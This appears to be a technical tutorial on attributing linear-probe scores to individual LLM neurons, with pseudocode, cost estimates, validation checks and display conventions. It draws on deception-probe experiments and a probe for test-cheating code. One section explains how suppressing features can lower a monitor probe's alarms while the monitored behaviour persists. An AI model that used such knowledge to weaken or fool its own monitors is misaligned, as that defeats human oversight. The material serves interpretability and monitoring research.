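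Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested more directly whether the features that change a probe's output also change the behaviour the probe is about. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it output "True" or "False". Their probe was a published direction that separates true statements from false ones. They applied it to the layer 20 activations at the last token of the prompt, and used a sparse autoencoder to express those activations as 16,384 learned features.

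They ranked the features once for the probe and once for the model. The probe ranking used the size of w · d, where d is the vector a feature writes. This is the overlap from the formula above, without the activation. The model ranking used the average size of the gradient of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit with respect to the feature's activation. The top 200 features on the two lists had only 22 in common, which is still more than the two to three expected by chance.

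The researchers then subtracted 16 features at a time from the residual stream and let the model continue. The table shows averages over five repetitions with 600 statements each. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changed answers were not gibberish.

| Features suppressed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest overlap with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
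| Greatest gradient for the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Selected by overlap and activation | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features high on both lists changed twice as many answers as the features with the greatest overlap, but moved the probe's score less than a third as much. The size of a change in the probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. On a token map of the probe's score, the features that matter more for the answer would look fainter.

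But the probe direction did affect behaviour. Fully removing it changed 18.1% of answers. Features that the researchers selected with a learned mask, which accounts for both overlap and activation, changed almost as many. Ranking features by overlap alone was the weak method, because it ranks features highly even if they rarely fire. This suggests ranking neurons by a (w · v) instead of w · v, although the experiment didn't test neurons.

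Tiwari and colleagues also argue that the features high on both lists control the answer in a consistent direction. In a run on 800 statements, suppressing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The difference is smaller in proportion, because the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. About 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Suppression also lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%, so it didn't make the model more honest.

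The main results come from one model, one layer and one task. A second probe, which detects code that cheats on its tests, failed a preliminary check because the learned features reproduced only 26% of its score. Suppressing features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. Suppressing a neuron avoids this problem because the researcher changes the model's own activation rather than an approximation of it.

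### Retraining the probe after suppression

A fall in the probe's score also doesn't show that the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model stores the same binary fact y in two coordinates, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate just as well.

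In the same way, if two neurons represent finance in different directions and the probe reads only one of them, suppressing that neuron can lower the probe's accuracy to chance while the information remains. To test for this, the researcher suppresses the neuron throughout the training texts, trains a new probe on the resulting activations and compares its accuracy on new texts with the old probe's accuracy in the ordinary model. If the new probe does as well, other components carry the property in a form that a linear probe can read. If it does worse, suppression has made the property harder to read at that layer.

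Retraining also corrects for a neuron that moves every score by the same amount, since the new probe can adjust its bias. But the original and retrained probes have different directions and biases, so their token scores aren't on the same scale. A researcher should compare the probes' accuracy instead of subtracting one token map from the other.

Jiang removed directions, rather than neurons, from the 128-dimensional activations of small four-layer models. After he projected out the probe's direction, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in nearly every case. In a transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, probe accuracy was 100% both before and after the removal, but the model lost close to a third of its accuracy on the task. The model therefore depended on that direction, even though its activations still contained the information without it.

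To test whether the model needs the information itself, Jiang removes one probe direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe does better than chance or the budget of directions runs out. He then removes all those directions while the model runs and measures the loss as a share of its accuracy above chance:

loss = (ordinary accuracy - accuracy after removal) / (ordinary accuracy - chance)

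A model can depend heavily on a set of directions even when removing one of them has little effect. One task was to track how a series of moves reorders three objects. Removing a single direction lowered performance on it by at most 4.9% in any of the models, but removing about 96 directions from the transformer lowered it by 97%, compared with 4% for the same number of random directions. The same could be true of neurons. The new probe will often recover after a single neuron is removed because other neurons carry the same information. Its recovery shows that a probe can do without the neuron, but the model may still use it.

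The opposite happened in one run with a Mamba network, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, yet the model still solved the task. Either the model could solve the task without the information at that layer, or the information was still there in a form that linear probes can't read. The procedure cannot rule out the second possibility. Reducing a probe to chance is also harder in larger models. In models with 768-dimensional activations, only 4 of 16 tests reached chance before the limit of 256 directions.

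### When the probe is a monitor

A researcher who studies a monitor can reply that the probe's score is what matters, because the monitor acts on it. Suppose a misuse probe raises an alarm at "How do I kill a Python process?" and suppressing a neuron that fires at "kill" brings the score below the threshold. The neuron's effect on the score explains the false alarm even if the model gives the same answer without the neuron. Retraining the probe would not help explain the alarm, because the deployed probe keeps its old weights. The monitor may also need to detect things the model doesn't act on, such as the toxic quotation in the harassment report.

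The reply is right about explaining alarms, but the score still doesn't measure behaviour, which is usually what the monitor is meant to warn about. In the deception experiment, suppressing features that ranked high for the probe but not for the answer moved the probe's score by about 24% and changed only 6% of answers. Weakening such features could make a monitor raise fewer alarms while leaving most of the behaviour intact. An engineer who edits neurons to reduce false alarms should therefore check that the monitor still catches real misuse.

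A researcher can compare a neuron's effect on a monitor's probe with its effect on the model's output by drawing two token maps from the same suppression runs, one showing the change in the probe's score and the other the change in the output. In the harassment report, a neuron might show an effect across the quotation on the probe's map and no effect anywhere on a map for the word "removed". That would show that the neuron affects the monitor but not this word. To learn whether the model uses the neuron's information elsewhere, the researcher would have to measure other outputs, such as whether the model refuses to repeat the quotation when a user asks.

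## How to build and check the graph

The procedure below builds a graph for one text from a trained probe and a set of texts. It uses gradients to find promising neurons among hundreds of thousands, then suppresses only those neurons to measure their effects.

1. Fix the probe's direction and layer, the tokens it reads and the pooling rule. Choose the graph's target, which is either the pooled score or the score at one reading position.
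2. Choose the replacement value. Zero matches deleting the neuron, while its mean over many texts shows what its firing on this text adds to its usual level. Leave the beginning-of-text token alone.
3. Rank every neuron up to the probe's layer by gradient, once by its effect on the pooled score and once by the summed sizes of its token-level effects. The second ranking catches neurons whose effects cancel in the pooled score. Take the top neurons from each.
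4. Fill in an estimated effect table for each neuron on this shortlist.
5. Suppress each of these neurons in real runs, at one firing position at a time and then at all of them. A large gap between estimate and measurement suggests that suppression moved attention or crossed a threshold.
6. Prune. Keep the smallest set of neuron-at-token nodes that preserves most of the target when every other neuron is at its replacement value.
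7. Score the arrows between the remaining nodes and draw the graph.

The pseudocode keeps the earlier sign convention, in which a positive effect means that suppression raised the score.

```
# a[k,i]   activation of neuron k at token i, ordinary run
# ref[k]   replacement value of neuron k
# s[j]     probe score at token j;   P = pooling rule
# T        target: P(s), or s[j] at one chosen token j
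# Use only neurons that feed the probe. Never suppress token 1.
```

# Steps 3 and 4: rank neurons, estimate tables
for each text t in search_texts:
    s, a = run(t)
    g = gradient of P(s) with respect to a
    pooled[t,k] = | sum over i>1 of (ref[k] - a[k,i]) * g[k,i] |
    for each reading position j:
        g = gradient of s[j] with respect to a
        est[t,k,i,j] = (ref[k] - a[k,i]) * g[k,i]
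    spread[t,k] = mean over j of (sum over i>1 of |est[t,k,i,j]|)
shortlist = top K neurons by mean of pooled over texts
            and top K by mean of spread over texts

# Step 5: suppress the shortlist
for each text t in search_texts, each neuron k in shortlist:
    s = ordinary scores of t
    for each firing position i > 1:
        s2 = run(t) with a[k,i] set to ref[k]
        E[t,k,i,j] = s2[j] - s[j]          for every j >= i
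        F[t,k,i]   = T(s2) - T(s)
    s2 = run(t) with a[k,i] set to ref[k] at every i > 1
    D[t,k] = T(s2) - T(s)
    J[t,k] = D[t,k] - sum over i of F[t,k,i]

# Step 6: prune the graph of one text t
order = nodes (k,i), largest |F[t,k,i]| first
M = T in the ordinary run
B = T with every neuron at ref
for m = 10, 20, 40, ... up to the whole list:
    C = T with every neuron at ref except the first m nodes
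    stop if (C - B) / (M - B) lies between 0.8 and 1.2

# Step 7: score arrows
gT = gradient of T with respect to a
for each kept node (q,v):
    h = gradient of a[q,v] with respect to a,
        blocked at the MLP blocks in between
    for each kept node (k,i) in an earlier layer, i <= v:
        arrow = (ref[k] - a[k,i]) * h[k,i] * gT[q,v]
for each kept node (k,i):
    arrow to probe = (ref[k] - a[k,i]) * (gradient of T with
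                     respect to a[k,i], blocked at later MLP blocks)
```

The gradients can come from RelP or from the unmodified model. RelP leaves out neurons that act by changing attention patterns, so a researcher who suspects that such neurons matter should rank the neurons with both kinds of gradient and merge the lists. If M and B are almost equal, the ratio in step 6 is meaningless, and the researcher should choose a text on which the neurons change the target more. If no set reaches 0.8, the shortlist is too short.

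The arrow formula gives the same result as Arora and colleagues' formula, apart from the sign convention and the choice of reference value. Unlike theirs, it does not divide by the target neuron's activation, which can be close to zero.

### What it costs on Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. These dimensions fit the labels in Arora and colleagues' circuits, which count from zero up to layer 31 and neuron 14,335. The model therefore has 458,752 neurons, and a text of 100 tokens has 45,875,200 neuron-token pairs. The table assumes a probe after the last layer and, for simplicity, counts all 100 tokens.

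| Task | Model runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress every neuron at each token separately | 45,875,200 forward | Exact effect table for every neuron |
| Suppress every neuron at all tokens together | 458,752 forward | Exact sequence-level effect of every neuron |
| Gradient of the pooled score | 1 forward, 1 backward | Estimated effect of every pair on the pooled score |
| Gradient of each token's score | 1 forward, 100 backward | Estimated effect table for every neuron |
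| Suppress 100 shortlisted neurons both ways | 10,101 forward | Exact tables and sequence-level effects for the shortlist |

Each suppression run yields the probe's score at every reading position, so filling in every column of the effect table takes no extra runs. With gradients, one backward pass covers every neuron at every firing position, but only for one output.

A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, or 1.6 trillion operations for 8 billion weights and 100 tokens. On a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, suppressing every pair would take about 51 hours for this one text. The 10,101 runs for the shortlist would take about 40 seconds for this text and a little over an hour for 100 such texts. Real runs take longer because of some overhead.

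The runs take less time for a probe in the middle of the model. If the probe sits after layer 16, only 229,376 neurons can affect it and each run can stop at that layer, which cuts the 51 hours to about 13. Memory can also run short, because the estimated tables for all 458,752 neurons have 2.3 billion cells that can be nonzero under causal attention. It's better to add up the ranking scores during the backward passes and store full tables only for the shortlist.

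### Selecting by sign and stability

Sorting nodes by the absolute size of their effect can fill a graph with neurons that push the score the wrong way, or with neurons whose effect changes sign between samples of texts. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy for each problem. It selected connections between attention heads and MLP blocks to explain next-word predictions, so its results apply to neurons and probes only by analogy.

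To test stability, they drew ten random samples of the training examples, allowing repeats, and scored every connection on each. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, 9.1% of connections had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others. The stability filter computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a connection's ten scores and keeps the connection only if the interval

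μ ± 1.96 σ / √10

lies entirely on one side of a threshold.

The interval μ ± 1.96 σ/√10 is too narrow for judging whether a score would hold up on new texts. The spread between resamples, σ, already estimates the uncertainty of the score, and dividing by √10 shrinks it to about a third. With μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.10, this interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16, so the connection passes a threshold of zero. It fails with the interval μ ± 1.96 σ, which runs from -0.10 to 0.30. For neurons, a researcher can resample whole texts from the stored values of D without running the model again, so a thousand resamples are practical.

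The fix for the sign problem is to reserve a share of the circuit's places for the connections with the highest positive scores, then fill the rest with the remaining connections that have the largest absolute scores. With 200 places and a share of 0.6, the first 120 go to connections with positive scores. A positive score here means the connection helps the behaviour, which corresponds to a negative entry in an effect table.

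The table shows how far the circuits' faithfulness was from the ideal value of 1 on the validation data, averaged over circuit sizes.

| Model and task | Absolute size only | Stable connections only | Share reserved for positive connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 |
| Gemma 2 2B, indirect object | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
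| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Gemma 2 2B, science questions | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 |

The stability filter made the circuits worse in four of the six cases, and in one of them by a factor of eleven. Reserving places for positive connections helped in three cases and hurt in three, even though Nikankin and colleagues tuned the reserved share for each model and task.

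On a second measure, which ranks connections by signed score and averages faithfulness, the filter improved all six cases. But this measure has no upper limit. For GPT-2 small it rose from 2.93 to 3.19, which means the circuits exaggerated the behaviour about threefold because they left out the connections that reduce it.

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual step-by-step selection with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness barely improved. They take this as a sign that the scores don't match the connections' real importance. For a probe graph, effort is therefore better spent measuring effects than optimising the selection.

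A graph showing what drives a false alarm can include only neurons whose suppression lowers the score, but a graph meant to reproduce the score also needs the neurons whose suppression raises it. In that case, marking unstable neurons, for instance with a dashed outline, is safer than deleting them.

### Four ways to show the result

| Display | Question it answers | Positions shown |
|---|---|---|
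| One bar per neuron | Which neurons change the pooled score most when suppressed? | None |
| Neuron-by-token heat map | At which tokens does each neuron matter? | Firing or reading, but not both |
| Firing-by-reading table for one neuron | How far does this neuron's effect travel? | Both |
| Graph with neuron-at-token nodes | By which route do neurons at different tokens reach the score? | Firing positions, with one target |

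The heat map is the easiest to misread. In the four-token example, setting the neuron to zero at every token raises the mean score by 0.15, but the neuron's row on the heat map depends on which positions the map shows.

| Position shown | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 0 | -0.30 | +0.30 | +0.15 |

Both rows add up to +0.15, but token 2 has opposite signs in the two rows. The firing map shows that the neuron's entire effect on the mean came from its firing at token 2. The reading map shows that the score fell at token 2 and rose at the next two tokens. A map of input tokens would differ from both. The caption therefore needs to say which kind of position the map shows, and both maps should be printed if there is room.

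In a graph, the area of a node should show the size of the measured change in the target when the neuron is suppressed at that token. The width of an arrow should show the size of the estimated change that passes directly from one node to the next, in the same units. Colour should show the sign of the change, with one colour where suppression lowers the score and another where suppression raises it. Heat maps and tables should use a colour scale centred on zero.

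An arrow's colour shows whether the effect along that path raises or lowers the probe's score, not whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Suppose neuron A adds 0.5 to neuron B's activation, and each unit of B's activation lowers the score by 0.3. A excites B, but this path lowers the score by 0.15, so suppressing A would raise it by that amount. Colouring arrows by excitation would give this one the opposite colour.

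A complete caption might read: "Change in the layer-16 finance probe's mean score when each neuron is set to zero at one firing position. Blue means suppression lowers the score, and orange means suppression raises it. Node sizes are measured, and arrow widths are estimated from gradients. The beginning-of-text token is excluded." Because the arrow widths are estimates, the arrows leaving a node may not add up to its measured size.

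### Labelling neurons that fire both ways

In many newer models, a neuron's activation can be negative, and the neuron then writes the opposite of its output vector. The texts that drive it strongly negative can have nothing in common with those that drive it strongly positive, so it needs two labels, one for each sign. Arora and colleagues put the sign in the neuron's name, so L23/N8079- is neuron 8,079 in layer 23 when its activation is negative.

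In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They gave each node the description that matched the sign of its activation on the prompt, and GPT-5 mini then grouped nodes with related descriptions. For Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini placed 21.6% of neurons in a group, compared with 60.2% of learned features. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. They didn't compare separate descriptions with a single description per neuron, so the experiment doesn't show how much separating them helps.

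The grouping method ignores each node's layer and token. A neuron that fires at "Dallas" and another that fires at the end of the question can therefore end up in the same "Texas" group, which would undo the separation that a token-level graph is meant to provide. Grouping only nodes at the same token, or in the same span, avoids this.

A label can also be accurate but uninformative. For groups of learned features on addition problems, a language model shown a group's description picked out a member from ten candidates 87% of the time. But only 12 of the 1,885 group names described a step in the arithmetic, while most described surface tokens such as digits and plus signs.

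### What circuit-tracer can do

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) is an open-source library that builds, displays and tests attribution graphs of the kind developed at Anthropic. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next words, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. It also accepts any function of the logits, such as the difference between two words' logits. This option doesn't cover a probe in the middle of the model, because the probe's output isn't a function of the logits.

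A later version may come closer. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 lists a demonstration of custom targets, which can be "specific logits or directions". In principle, a linear probe's w is such a direction. The page doesn't specify the layer or token at which the library applies the direction, so a researcher needs to confirm both in the code before using it for a probe. The package comes from a fork, not from the repository it asks users to cite.

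The library requires a transcoder for every MLP block and doesn't handle raw neurons. A transcoder is the kind of network that supplies the learned features in Anthropic's graphs. Hanna and colleagues list attribution to neurons above an activation threshold as a future addition. The library's default limit is 7,500 feature nodes, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 46 million neuron-token pairs on a 100-token text. PyPI lists ready-made transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B but not for Llama 3.1 8B.

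For raw neurons, the code that Arora and colleagues released is a better starting point, with the probe's score in place of the logits. Circuit-tracer's display conventions are still useful. Its interface lets a reader click on a node to see its incoming and outgoing connections. Its default pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the estimated influence, but that estimate comes from gradients, so it can't replace the real runs in step 6.

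### Checks and pass conditions

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, describes them as hypotheses that researchers can validate with interventions. The cut-offs below are rules of thumb rather than published standards, and researchers should set them before looking at any results.

| Check | What to do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons of matched activation | For each neuron, suppress 99 others from its layer whose activations lie about as far from their replacement values | The neuron's effect on the pooled score is larger than all 99 |
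| Shuffled-label probes | Train 99 probes on randomly reassigned labels and apply them to the same suppressed runs | The effect, in standard deviations of each probe's score, is larger on the real probe than on at least 95 of the 99 |
| Joint against summed suppression | Compare D with the sum of the separate effects F | The size of J is at most 10% of the summed sizes of the separate effects |
| Second replacement value | Repeat the runs with the mean instead of zero, or the reverse | At least 90% of nodes keep their sign, and the two rankings correlate at 0.8 or more |
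| Held-out texts | Fix the list of neurons and repeat on texts that played no part in choosing it | Faithfulness stays between 0.8 and 1.2, and each neuron's mean effect keeps its sign |

Matching on activation makes the random neurons a fair comparison. Most neurons barely activate on any one text, so the shortlisted neurons would easily show larger effects than an unmatched sample. The comparison should use held-out texts, because the shortlisted neurons were chosen for their large effects on the search texts. The whole graph should also be compared with a random graph of the same size. On the benchmark that Nikankin and colleagues used, Arora and colleagues report that random circuits in Llama 3.1 were 0.74 away from ideal faithfulness on average, compared with 0.08 for circuits found with RelP.

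The shuffled-label check requires no new model runs if the researcher has saved the residual stream at the probe's layer from each suppressed run, since applying a linear probe is only a dot product. A neuron fails the check if suppressing it changes the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels about as much as it changes the real probe's score, probably because the neuron writes a large vector. Passing doesn't show that the neuron carries the property. To show that, the researcher has to retrain the probe after suppressing the neuron.

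If the held-out texts all follow one template, the researcher can keep the same neuron-at-token nodes. In free text the tokens don't line up, so the researcher has to leave each listed neuron intact at every token. This tests which neurons were chosen, but not which tokens they were matched to.

A graph that fails a check can sometimes still be used. The neuron in the four-token example fails the replacement check because its effect on the mean score changes sign depending on whether its activation is replaced with zero or with its average. Both results are correct, so both should be reported with their reference values. If a neuron fails the joint check, the cells of its firing map don't add up to the sequence-level effect, and the caption should describe each cell as the effect of suppressing the neuron at that position alone. Under mean pooling, the neuron's reading map from the joint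 run still adds up exactly to the sequence-level effect.
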